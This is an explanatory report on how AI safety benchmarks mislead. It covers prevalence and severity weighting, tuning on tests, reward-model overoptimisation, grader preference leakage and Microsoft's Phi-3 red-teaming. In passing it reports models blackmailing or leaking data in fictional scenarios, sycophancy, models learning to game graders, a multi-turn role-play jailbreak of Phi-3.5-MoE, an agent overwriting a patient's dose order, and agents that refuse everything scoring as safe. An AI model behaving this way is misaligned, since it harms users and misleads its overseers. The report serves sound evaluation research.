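A random sample also cannot contain a harm that is missing from the list the designers sampled from. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (the 81% mentioned earlier) cover only predefined, known risks. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, and five cover problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but neglected in safety testing. Only two are designed to find risks that nobody has foreseen. One of these used test questions written by language models and revealed sycophancy. Some ways of testing are more likely than others to find harms that nobody has listed.

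Designers also need to define what they are sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the concept they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as one example. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How often people make each kind of request

An overall refusal rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the designers included. In real use some dangerous requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the rate of failure for each kind of request by its prevalence:

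estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result is an estimate of the share of all requests that ask for a particular kind of harmful content and receive an answer. Yu and colleagues calculated this for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They took the refusal rates from an existing benchmark and the prevalence figures from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

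Two of the four products in their main table do not match the inputs printed beside them. The table gives about 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but multiplying the inputs gives about 0.0015 and 0.009. The table below uses the recomputed values.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Answered requests in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 110 |
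| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 690 |
| Violence | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 15,000 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.009 | 90,000 |

The mistake is probably in the order of the rows, since an appendix to the same paper lists the refusal rates for violence and sexual content the other way round. With either set of rates, sexual content is by far the most frequent. In the table above, the model refuses a slightly higher share of sexual requests than violent ones, but it answers about six times as many because people make them far more often.

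The accuracy of these estimates depends on the prevalence figures. *WildChat* also reports figures for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, where only 0.08% of the material is sexual and 0.06% is violent. With those figures, the estimated frequency is about 0.00012 for both categories, and the difference between them disappears. ShareGPT's prevalence for self-harm and hate is 0.00% after rounding, so the formula would give no answered requests of either kind, which a company with ten million conversations could not safely assume.

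Another weakness of the formula is that it treats every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, even a careful and kind one. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, although the real ones may be milder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias in WildChat and intend only to show rough magnitudes. The method works well for that purpose, since rounding or a somewhat inaccurate refusal rate is unlikely to account for a difference of several hundred times between self-harm and sexual content.

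The number of people who use a product matters too. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to US teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. But the researchers put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large. They did not observe any injuries. A regulator with few staff has a good reason to look at the more popular chatbot first, even if a teenager is equally likely to get a poor reply from either.

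### How bad each defect is

How often a defect occurs doesn't show how severe it is. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. Most benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail proportions, which count an insult and instructions for an overdose equally.

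A system with fewer defects can be more dangerous. Suppose System A produces 100 defects in 10,000 replies, all of them insults. System B produces 50 defects in the same number of replies, of which 40 are insults and 10 are instructions for a lethal overdose. System B's defect rate is 0.5%, half of System A's. Suppose also that an insult counts as 1 unit of harm and a set of overdose instructions counts as 100. System A's expected harm is then 100 units, and System B's is 40 + (10 × 100), or 1,040.

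The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but System B comes out worse as long as an overdose instruction counts for more than six insults, and few people would dispute that it should. A small test could still miss the problem. System B gives overdose instructions in 0.1% of its replies, so a test of 1,000 replies would include none about 37% of the time, and System B would seem only occasionally rude.

Real models can also have similar expected harm scores even when one tends to give more dangerous answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calculates this score by multiplying the share of queries that a model answers by the average severity of its answers. GPT-3.5 answered every query, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld an answer to 10.5% of queries, but its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.1. Their expected harm scores were almost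 identical, at 69.6 and 69.0.

DeepSeek's score also depends on whether the tester counts an empty reply as a refusal. The model openly refused only 2.5% of queries and returned nothing for another 8%. If empty replies don't count as refusals, its expected harm rises to about 75. In the same results, however, severity varied little between models, and the refusal rate alone predicted the ranking by expected harm very well. A rate alone may be good enough when the models' worst replies are about equally bad, but testers have to measure severity to know whether they are.

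In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used a language model to grade replies on a scale from negligible to high harm. When users had malicious aims, models that OpenAI had trained to give a safe answer instead of simply refusing produced fewer replies in the highest category and more in the low category. A pass-or-fail rate that counted both categories as unsafe would not have shown this improvement. However, the scale combines severity with likelihood, so the highest category includes both an unlikely catastrophe and a moderate harm that will probably happen.

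It may be better to score a harm's severity and likelihood separately, since likelihood depends on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how severe a possible harm is and how likely it is to happen to a particular user, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on major debt gets a 7 for likelihood if the user has no income. Someone with savings and a secure salary might follow the same advice without much danger.

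Some harms can be compared in money. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of copyright claims against a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiplied that number by a benchmark failure rate of 0.6%, an assumed 1% prevalence of jailbreak attempts, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The 1% is probably too high because it covers all jailbreaks; they had no figure for those that seek protected text.

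Using the typical award, however, probably makes the estimate too low. The typical award is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise considerably. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times the midpoint and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year. Injuries may be distributed just as unevenly, in which case a severity score based on the typical defect would understate the total harm.

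### Safety scores that follow general ability

Weighting doesn't help if the test items measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined results from a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' safety scores correlated with it. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability. A company could therefore raise those scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

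The other half did not fit this pattern. More able models tended to do somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and much worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons. A safety test whose scores rise closely with ability can still be useful, because a more able model may cause fewer accidents, but the developer can't credit the higher score to its safety work.

Later studies with newer models support part of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to results on ability tests than to each other. More able models tended to score worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal, and of excessive refusal of harmless requests, were exceptions.

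BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a model's ability can affect its safety score. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both as the same error. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. They also report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

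Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same label, whether for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often produced only weakly related rankings of models. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The researchers point out that weak agreement may simply mean that bias or refusal has several distinct parts. Even so, if a regulator accepts "a bias test" without naming one, the company can pick the test on which its model looks best.

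For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, the link with ability is much less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge did better on simulated retail tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks, and more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34, and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too great to establish that either relation had really changed.

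Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark seemed to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 models would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Some of the agent benchmarks can also give a good score for the wrong reason. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to help a criminal and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best score of the 18 models, and lack of skill may have contributed. In R-Judge, a model sorts records of agents at work into safe and unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure, beating five of the 21 models with usable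 results, because the measure gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record.

### Tests made of difficult prompts

Designers often fill safety tests with jailbreaks and other prompts they expect to cause failures. Developers can fairly say that the resulting rate overstates the risk in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues report that well-known jailbreak patterns appeared in 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries in WildChat, or about 0.95%. If a chatbot failed on 20% of those prompts and never on anything else, its defect rate in use would be about 0.19%.

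Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use. This is reasonable when a test leaves out important harms, but wrong as a general rule for tests made of attacks. Their own prevalence formula converts failure rates of 2% to 19% into frequencies below 1%.

A rate of 0.19% would still mean 19,000 defects in ten million conversations. People who want dangerous information can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. When a single success could lead to many deaths, the regulator needs to know whether a determined person can get the information, and the average rate across all conversations does little to show that.

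A difficult test can show that a failure is possible, though changes in wording may affect how often it occurs. Like other defect rates, its result can help check a fix or compare two models. Some evidence suggests that results carry over from one kind of attack to another. Wang and colleagues found that models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The estimate is based on 19 models, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

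A good result on difficult prompts is some reason to expect good replies to easier requests for the same dangerous material. It is much weaker evidence about harms that arise when users aren't trying to get around the safeguards, such as flattery from the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

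## Testing a model with the instrument used to tune it

Developers use safety tests to improve their models as well as to evaluate them. If a test shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developers will try to fix the problem, and the quickest way to check the fix is to run the same test again. But a good score supports the claim that a system is safe only if it is independent of the tuning, and it no longer is once developers have used the test to shape or choose the model.

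A developer can make a test less independent of the model in four ways. It can pick the version of the model that happened to do best on the test, train the model on failures the test found, reward the model for outputs the grader scores well, or use a grader related to the model that wrote the tested model's training data. Any of these can lower the measured defect rate by more than the true one, even if everyone is honest.

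### Choosing among release candidates

Developers often train several versions of a model, known as release candidates, and release the one that does best in testing. Suppose that 20 candidates all have a true defect rate of 5%, and that the developer tests each on 400 prompts with a perfect grader. A candidate will produce 20 defects on average, but some will produce more by chance and others fewer. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, is

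√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4 defects, or about 1.1 percentage points

Under the binomial distribution, which describes counts of this kind, a single candidate has about a 3.55% chance of producing 12 defects or fewer, which is a score of 3% or better. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.0355)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

The best candidate therefore has about a 50% chance of scoring 3% or lower, and its average score is 3.1%. It is no safer than the other 19, and its expected score on 400 new prompts would be 5%.

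The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of five would score 3.8% on average, and the best of 100 would score 2.5%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it treats the winner as the only candidate. An exact 95% interval lies entirely below the true rate of 5% about 2% of the time for a single candidate and about 32% of the time for the best of 20.

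Real candidates usually differ in quality, so picking the lowest score is a sensible way to find a safer one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), includes a formula for this situation. If true quality and measurement noise both follow a normal distribution, the expected true rate of a candidate is

average rate + (score − average rate) × variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

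Suppose the candidates' true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the noise is still 1.1 points. The lowest score among 20 candidates will then be about 2.2%, but the expected true rate of that candidate is about 3.7%. By choosing it, the developer has made the product safer but has published a rate that is, on average, about 1.5 points too low.

The candidates' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts. This reduces the effect of luck: with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of equally good candidates, the best of 20 would score about 3.6% instead of 3.1%. A developer that also considers speed and quality may not choose the candidate with the lowest defect rate. To judge how much of a score is luck, a regulator needs to know how many candidates the developer tested and how the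 rejected ones scored.

### Training on the failures that a test found

A developer can also take the prompts that a model failed and add them to the training data with good replies. Suppose the invented chatbot fails 50 of 1,000 test prompts, and the developer trains it until it passes all of them. The observed defect rate falls from 5% to zero. If the chatbot has only memorised the 50 replies, its defect rate on similar prompts from the public is still about 5%. If its replies to similar prompts have improved too, that rate may be close to zero. Repeating the test gives the same result in both cases. The rule of three gives no useful limit here, because the developer has trained the chatbot on the test prompts it failed.

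Repair also changes which weaknesses are left. If the chatbot has 100 separate weaknesses, each causing an equal share of its defects, and the test triggers 60 of them, training that completely removes those 60 lowers the true defect rate from 5% to 2%. That is a large improvement, but running the test again will not find any of the 40 remaining weaknesses, because it cannot trigger them.

A developer that reruns only the failed prompts can see an improvement where there is none. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If every prompt has a one in 20 chance of failing, a test of 1,000 prompts will find about 50 failures. If the developer changes nothing and runs those 50 again, only two or three will fail, which looks like a 95% reduction. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts, or repeating each prompt many times before and after the fix, avoids this mistake.

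### Learning what the grader rewards

Training can also teach a model its grader's mistakes, such as the preference for apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. Testing the model on new prompts will not reveal the problem if the same grader scores the answers.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model less toxic and then had people judge whether it had worked. They measured toxicity mainly with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. They used the same classifier to remove toxic documents from the model's training data. They also filtered some models' outputs, but with a separate classifier, to avoid using Perspective to both filter and score the same text.

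Each model continued each prompt 25 times, and the researchers recorded how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For toxic prompts, this happened 87% of the time with the untreated model. The strictest filtering of the training data reduced the rate to 41%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 8%. For non-toxic prompts, the same two steps reduced the rate from 44% to 17% and then to 1%.

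Human raters also judged the treated models to be less toxic, so the improvement was real. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the treatment became stronger. After strong treatment, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives. Of the high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

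Some of this would happen without any optimisation against the classifier, because real defects had become rarer. But the result limits what the developer can learn from improving the same score further. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether lowering the score further would make the text less toxic to people or only worsen the side effects, which were already substantial. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model's ability to predict text declined more for text about women and minority ethnic groups, and for text in African-American English, than for other text.

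The toxic text that a classifier misses also matters, because filtering leaves it in place. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short examples to test a later version of Perspective, including blackmail, veiled sexual harassment and polite exclusion by race. Perspective caught only 5% of the examples that the researchers considered toxic. It would do much better on ordinary text, since the researchers wrote most of the examples to defeat it and supplied the human scores themselves. But the examples show the kinds of text that a developer could leave untouched while its model's toxicity score improved.

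The toxicity experiments compare a few strengths of filtering. Gao and colleagues studied what happens as optimisation continues, using reward models, which are trained on comparisons of replies to predict which reply people would prefer. Developers commonly use these models' scores to train chatbots. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against each smaller one. They could then check the smaller model's "proxy" score against the large model's "gold" score.

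One way to optimise is to generate n replies to a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the quality of the small reward model. (More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold score peaks when d reaches α/2β. At twice that distance it is back where it started, and all of the benefit has gone. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it for values up to 60,000.

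If the small reward model's errors had been simple random noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Its fall suggests that the selection was finding the kinds of replies that the small reward model overrated. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline, while a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The experiment measured general preferences instead of safety, and its gold standard was another language model, so its figures don't apply to defect rates. The pattern is still a good reason to check an improving score against a measure that wasn't used in the tuning.

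Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models, does without one and trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), methods of this type also over-optimise, and a formula that Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning describes the results well. The 2024 study measured true quality by GPT-4's preferences, so it too lacked a human check.

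Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given amount of feedback can support. They proved that, in a simplified model of training, the average gain can be no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of possible replies, K is the limit on how far the model may move from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the bound. If the developer lets the model move further than the feedback supports, the proxy score may rise without a matching gain in true quality.

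Because of the logarithm, extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns. If every reply is relevant, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a tenth. When Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger one, the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that optimising against a reward model closely resembles choosing the best of many random draws with imperfect information about each. Training a model against a grader is therefore much like picking among release candidates, but with far more possibilities.

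### When the grader is related to the model

Developers often train one language model on answers written by another. If the model that wrote the answers later acts as grader, it may favour replies that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set. The three large models then compared the students' replies on two general benchmarks.

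The researchers measured how much each grader inflated its own student's results. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 percentage points, or 20%, above that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this relative excess for the two students in a pair, so a score of 20% doesn't mean 20 percentage points.

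When the student was Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. The −0.1% score for GPT-4o and Llama showed no sign of favouritism. The pattern was the same with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. The bias is therefore common but not inevitable, and a regulator can't predict its size just from knowing that a grader wrote some of the training data.

The bias was smaller when the grader and the writer were more distantly related, as further tests with GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral student found:

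| Relation between the grader and the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the large models wrote answers for the student to copy, and 5.2% when they only chose between pairs of replies for direct preference optimisation. The score rose with the proportion of related answers in the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which they could call that proportion safe.

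The graders could not reliably identify which replies came from their own students, so they do not seem to have favoured those replies because they recognised them. But a simple text classifier matched replies to students with 82.4% accuracy, so the students must have learned detectable patterns. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies in a neutral style without changing their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9%. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect.

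Neither benchmark tests safety, so it is uncertain how much preference leakage distorts a defect rate. The effect was weakest on mathematical questions with definite answers and stronger on subjective ones. Judging whether a reply to a distressed user is acceptable seems closer to the subjective kind. It is easier to check whether a chatbot has reproduced a song lyric, because the texts can be compared, and this should leave less room for favouritism.

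Microsoft's later Phi-4 model is a less controlled example. In one round of training, GPT-4o scored pairs of replies and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring one. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes this round as particularly useful for ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its grader. Without the other round of preference training, this round raised the ArenaHard score from 56.7 to 69.8, while a mathematics score rose only from 77.1 to 77.6. Some of the ArenaHard gain may have occurred because GPT-4o and GPT-4 favor similar replies. But the round was also meant to improve open-ended replies, which ArenaHard tests and the mathematics benchmark doesn't, so real improvement is also a plausible explanation.

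### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

The four problems can occur together in an ordinary, careful development process. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle the company used to make its Phi-3 models safer. A team assembled safety data, trained the models on it, and ran a range of safety tests to choose release candidates. A red team, whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses, then examined the candidates. Its findings and the test results guided the next round of training, and the company repeated the cycle several times.

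The internal tests included the automated conversations and defect rates that Magooda and colleagues had developed. Microsoft used these tests to compare candidates throughout the process, then published the final candidates' scores on them. This is selection on a test, and outsiders cannot estimate the resulting bias because Microsoft did not publish the number of candidates or the scores of the rejected ones.

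GPT-4 rewrote some of the answers in the publicly available safety data used to train the Phi-3 models. It also played the user in the internal test conversations, graded the replies, and played the attacker in some of the red team's conversations. The Phi-3 models therefore learned partly from the model that graded them. The experiments on preference leakage suggest that this could favour Phi-3 over models with no such connection, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in this case.

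The published comparison with other companies' models has a further weakness, because Microsoft had used the same test to choose among its own candidate models and the other developers had no opportunity to do so. The Phi-3 models produced protected third-party content in 24% to 25% of the relevant conversations, compared with 37% for Llama 3, 38% for Gemma and 56% for Mistral. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one with Mistral, but small differences between the models deserve little weight.

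Microsoft reported a 75% average reduction in harmful content after testing the models before and after several rounds of the cycle on prompts that the red team had used. The company had also created training data to target the specific risks in the red team's reports. It did not state whether that data included the prompts or close copies of them. If it did, some of the reduction could be due to memorisation. Even if it didn't, the training had concentrated on the weaknesses that these prompts were good at exposing.

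The reduction is good evidence that the cycle fixed many of the faults it found. It doesn't show that harmful output fell by 75% in ordinary use, or how much it fell on attacks the red team hadn't tried. Microsoft warned that the underlying percentages were inflated because the red team had written the prompts to provoke harmful replies. That warning doesn't address the link between the prompts and the training.

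Several features made the process more trustworthy than a developer marking its own work. The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. It chose its categories of harm from Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI, and these didn't always match the categories in the training data. Its members checked the automated scores by hand and corrected them where necessary. They also used different software than the team that calculated the defect rates did.

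Microsoft published unflattering results too. On XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. Llama 3 did better on both, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and 2.4% of the safe ones. Microsoft also wrote that no single set of metrics could capture a model's full risk.

Later testing supported that warning. In August 2024 the company announced Phi-3.5-MoE, whose safety training had used the same red-teaming process and datasets, with slightly more samples. On the internal benchmark, its defect rate for continuing harmful text was 0.4%. The red team then tried a role-playing strategy over several turns of conversation, and the model produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested. The benchmark result may have been accurate for the conversations it covered,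 but it gave little indication of how the model would respond to a different approach.

### The case for tuning on a test

Tuning a product on a test is ordinary engineering. When a car performs badly in a crash test, the carmaker strengthens the frame and crashes another one. Programmers keep a test for each bug they fix and run it after every later change to check that the bug hasn't returned. If a chatbot gave instructions for suicide during a test, it would be much worse for the developer to leave the problem alone to preserve the test than to fix it and make the test a less reliable measure of safety.

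The experiments also show that tuning on an imperfect measure can improve a model. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic. In the reward model experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer that stops early enough gets a better model. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides more recent support for this defence. Plaut trained four models to use simulated tools more safely, with preferences based on one grader's scores. Each run trained on 72 of the 144 tasks and tested on the other 72, using a different grader. Safety scores improved substantially, and on average 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. The models had evidently learned more than how to score well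 with one grader on familiar tasks.

One task asked an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but did not specify the new dose. Before safety training, one of the models guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. After training, it asked what the dose should be. Developers should want this kind of change, and it is still an improvement even though a score guided the training.

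The study offers only limited support for safety scores in general, because all of the tasks came from one benchmark, both graders worked from the same list of risks for each task, and none of the four models was close to the state of the art. Across the training set-ups, the models that became safer also tended to become less helpful, and none became both very safe and very helpful. An agent that refuses to do anything can get full marks for safety on most of these tasks, so a regulator that saw only the safety score could mistake a useless agent for one with good judgement.

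A developer can therefore make some claims with a reused test and not others. It can show that the model no longer fails in the ways it failed before and, by rerunning the full test several times, that the improvement isn't due to random variation between runs. Both claims are about known faults, so the original prompts are the right ones for checking them.

A reused test can also signal a new problem. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives a 3.6% defect rate for continuing harmful text, while the Phi-3 models had scored between 0.3% and 1%. Microsoft had changed the grader from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference. But the higher rate still deserves investigation, since tuning would normally lower it.

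A reused test can't give the developer a reliable estimate of the remaining risk. If the invented chatbot fails on 0.5% of the prompts after its makers have spent months fixing its failures on them, its true failure rate in similar conversations with the public could be 0.5% or several times higher. Running the same test more times wouldn't narrow that range. The confidence interval is also unreliable, because it covers only the chance variation in which prompts were drawn and doesn't account for the tuning.

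An improvement on a reused test may still be real. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against diagnosing a particular kind of Goodhart effect from symptoms alone, because each kind requires evidence of the mechanism behind it. A developer that reports a sharp fall in its defect rate may have overfitted the test or may have made its model much safer. Finding out which requires evidence that the tuning could not have influenced.

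### Fresh tests and separate graders

The simplest remedy is to tune the model on one set of prompts and then test the finished version once on another. In the example with 20 equally good candidates, the winner would score about 3% on the old prompts and about 5% on the new ones. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* calls fresh data the surest protection against overfitting. To check the model's mathematical ability, Microsoft used American school competitions from November 2024, held after it had finished collecting training data. It looked at the results only after fixing its training settings.

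Safety testers usually have to write their own prompts and decide which replies are acceptable, whereas mathematics competitions supply new problems and an answer key every year. To measure a defect rate of about 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point, testers would need about 3,000 independent prompts. Grading the replies by hand, at two minutes each, would take 100 hours for one version of one model. If the developer then changes the model in response to the result, the prompts are no longer a fresh test.

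New prompts also need to differ from the old ones in more than small details, while being about as hard. If a program makes them by putting new names into the same templates, the model may already have learned how to handle them. If they are harder than the old prompts, the score will get worse even without overfitting. A tester can check whether they are harder by running a version of the model from before the tuning on both sets. If that version does equally well on both and the tuned version does worse on the new set, overfitting is the likelier explanation.

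A new test scored by the old grader would repeat that grader's mistakes. Plaut avoided this by swapping his two graders, so that each scored the models trained with the other. The full set of experiments took about 400 days of processing on a single graphics chip, or 20 hours for each training run, but adding a second grader to an existing test would take far less computing time. Checking the new grader against human judgement takes more effort than running it.

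A grader from another company may not be independent either. It may have learned from similar text or from answers written by the same third model, and most developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues also tried to correct biased graders without replacing them. Instructing the graders to be impartial didn't help. The most effective correction adjusted the scores using a separate set of human-graded examples, which reduced the study's measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

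### Limited queries and reusable holdouts

Fresh prompts are expensive, so a tester may want to reuse a hidden set. Keeping the prompts secret is not enough, because every score gives the developer some information about them. A developer that can submit unlimited versions will eventually find one that scores well by luck. It can also build each new version on the last lucky one, which may distort the result more than choosing once among separate candidates.

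The tester can limit the number of submissions and return only an overall rate, without revealing which prompts the model failed. A limit reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, cutting the candidates from 100 to 20 raises the winner's average score from 2.5% to 3.1%, still well below the true 5%. Withholding the failures is also a serious problem in safety testing. If a chatbot gives out lethal doses during the hidden test, the tester should tell the developer, who will then use those prompts to fix it.

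In 2015, computer scientists introduced a more elaborate method called the reusable holdout. The tester keeps two sets of prompts from the same source, an open set that the developer can study and a hidden set that it can't. For each submitted model, the tester compares the defect rates on the two sets. If they differ by less than a chosen margin, the tester returns only the open set's rate, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ by more, the tester returns the hidden set's rate with a small random amount added. The margin is also slightly random, so that the developer can't work out the exact hidden rate from the answers.

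Suppose the margin is about one percentage point. If a model scores 4.2% on the open prompts and 4.6% on the hidden ones, the test reports 4.2%. If a model has overfitted the open prompts and scores 1% on them but 4.6% on the hidden ones, the test reports roughly 4.6%. Each result of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the tester needs a new hidden set when the budget runs out. A developer whose changes mostly help beyond the open prompts can therefore submit many versions, while one that keeps overfitting will soon use up the budget.

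The method works best with large sets of prompts and fairly common defects. With only 400 hidden prompts and a true defect rate of 5%, the hidden score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points from chance, so a one-point margin would produce frequent false warnings. Reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of a point would take about 7,600 prompts. A one-point margin is also too wide for a chatbot that reports a defect rate of 0.5%, because the true rate could be nearly three times as high without triggering a warning. A reusable holdout protects only against overfitting to particular prompts, so a model can still learn the grader's mistakes.

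## ChatGPT's compliance scores in mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, reports large improvements in how ChatGPT handles conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Most of the figures are for an update to GPT-5, the default model, released on 3 October. OpenAI measured each area in three ways, so the figures are a good test of the premises about graders, samples and tuning.

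### One guide for teaching and grading

OpenAI based the work on detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each explains the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and describes ideal and undesired replies. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone has become attached to the model and is neglecting their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release.

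Using the same taxonomy to train and grade a model is reasonable, since a developer gains little by training it towards one idea of a good reply and grading it by another. But a high score then shows that the model has learned the taxonomy, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

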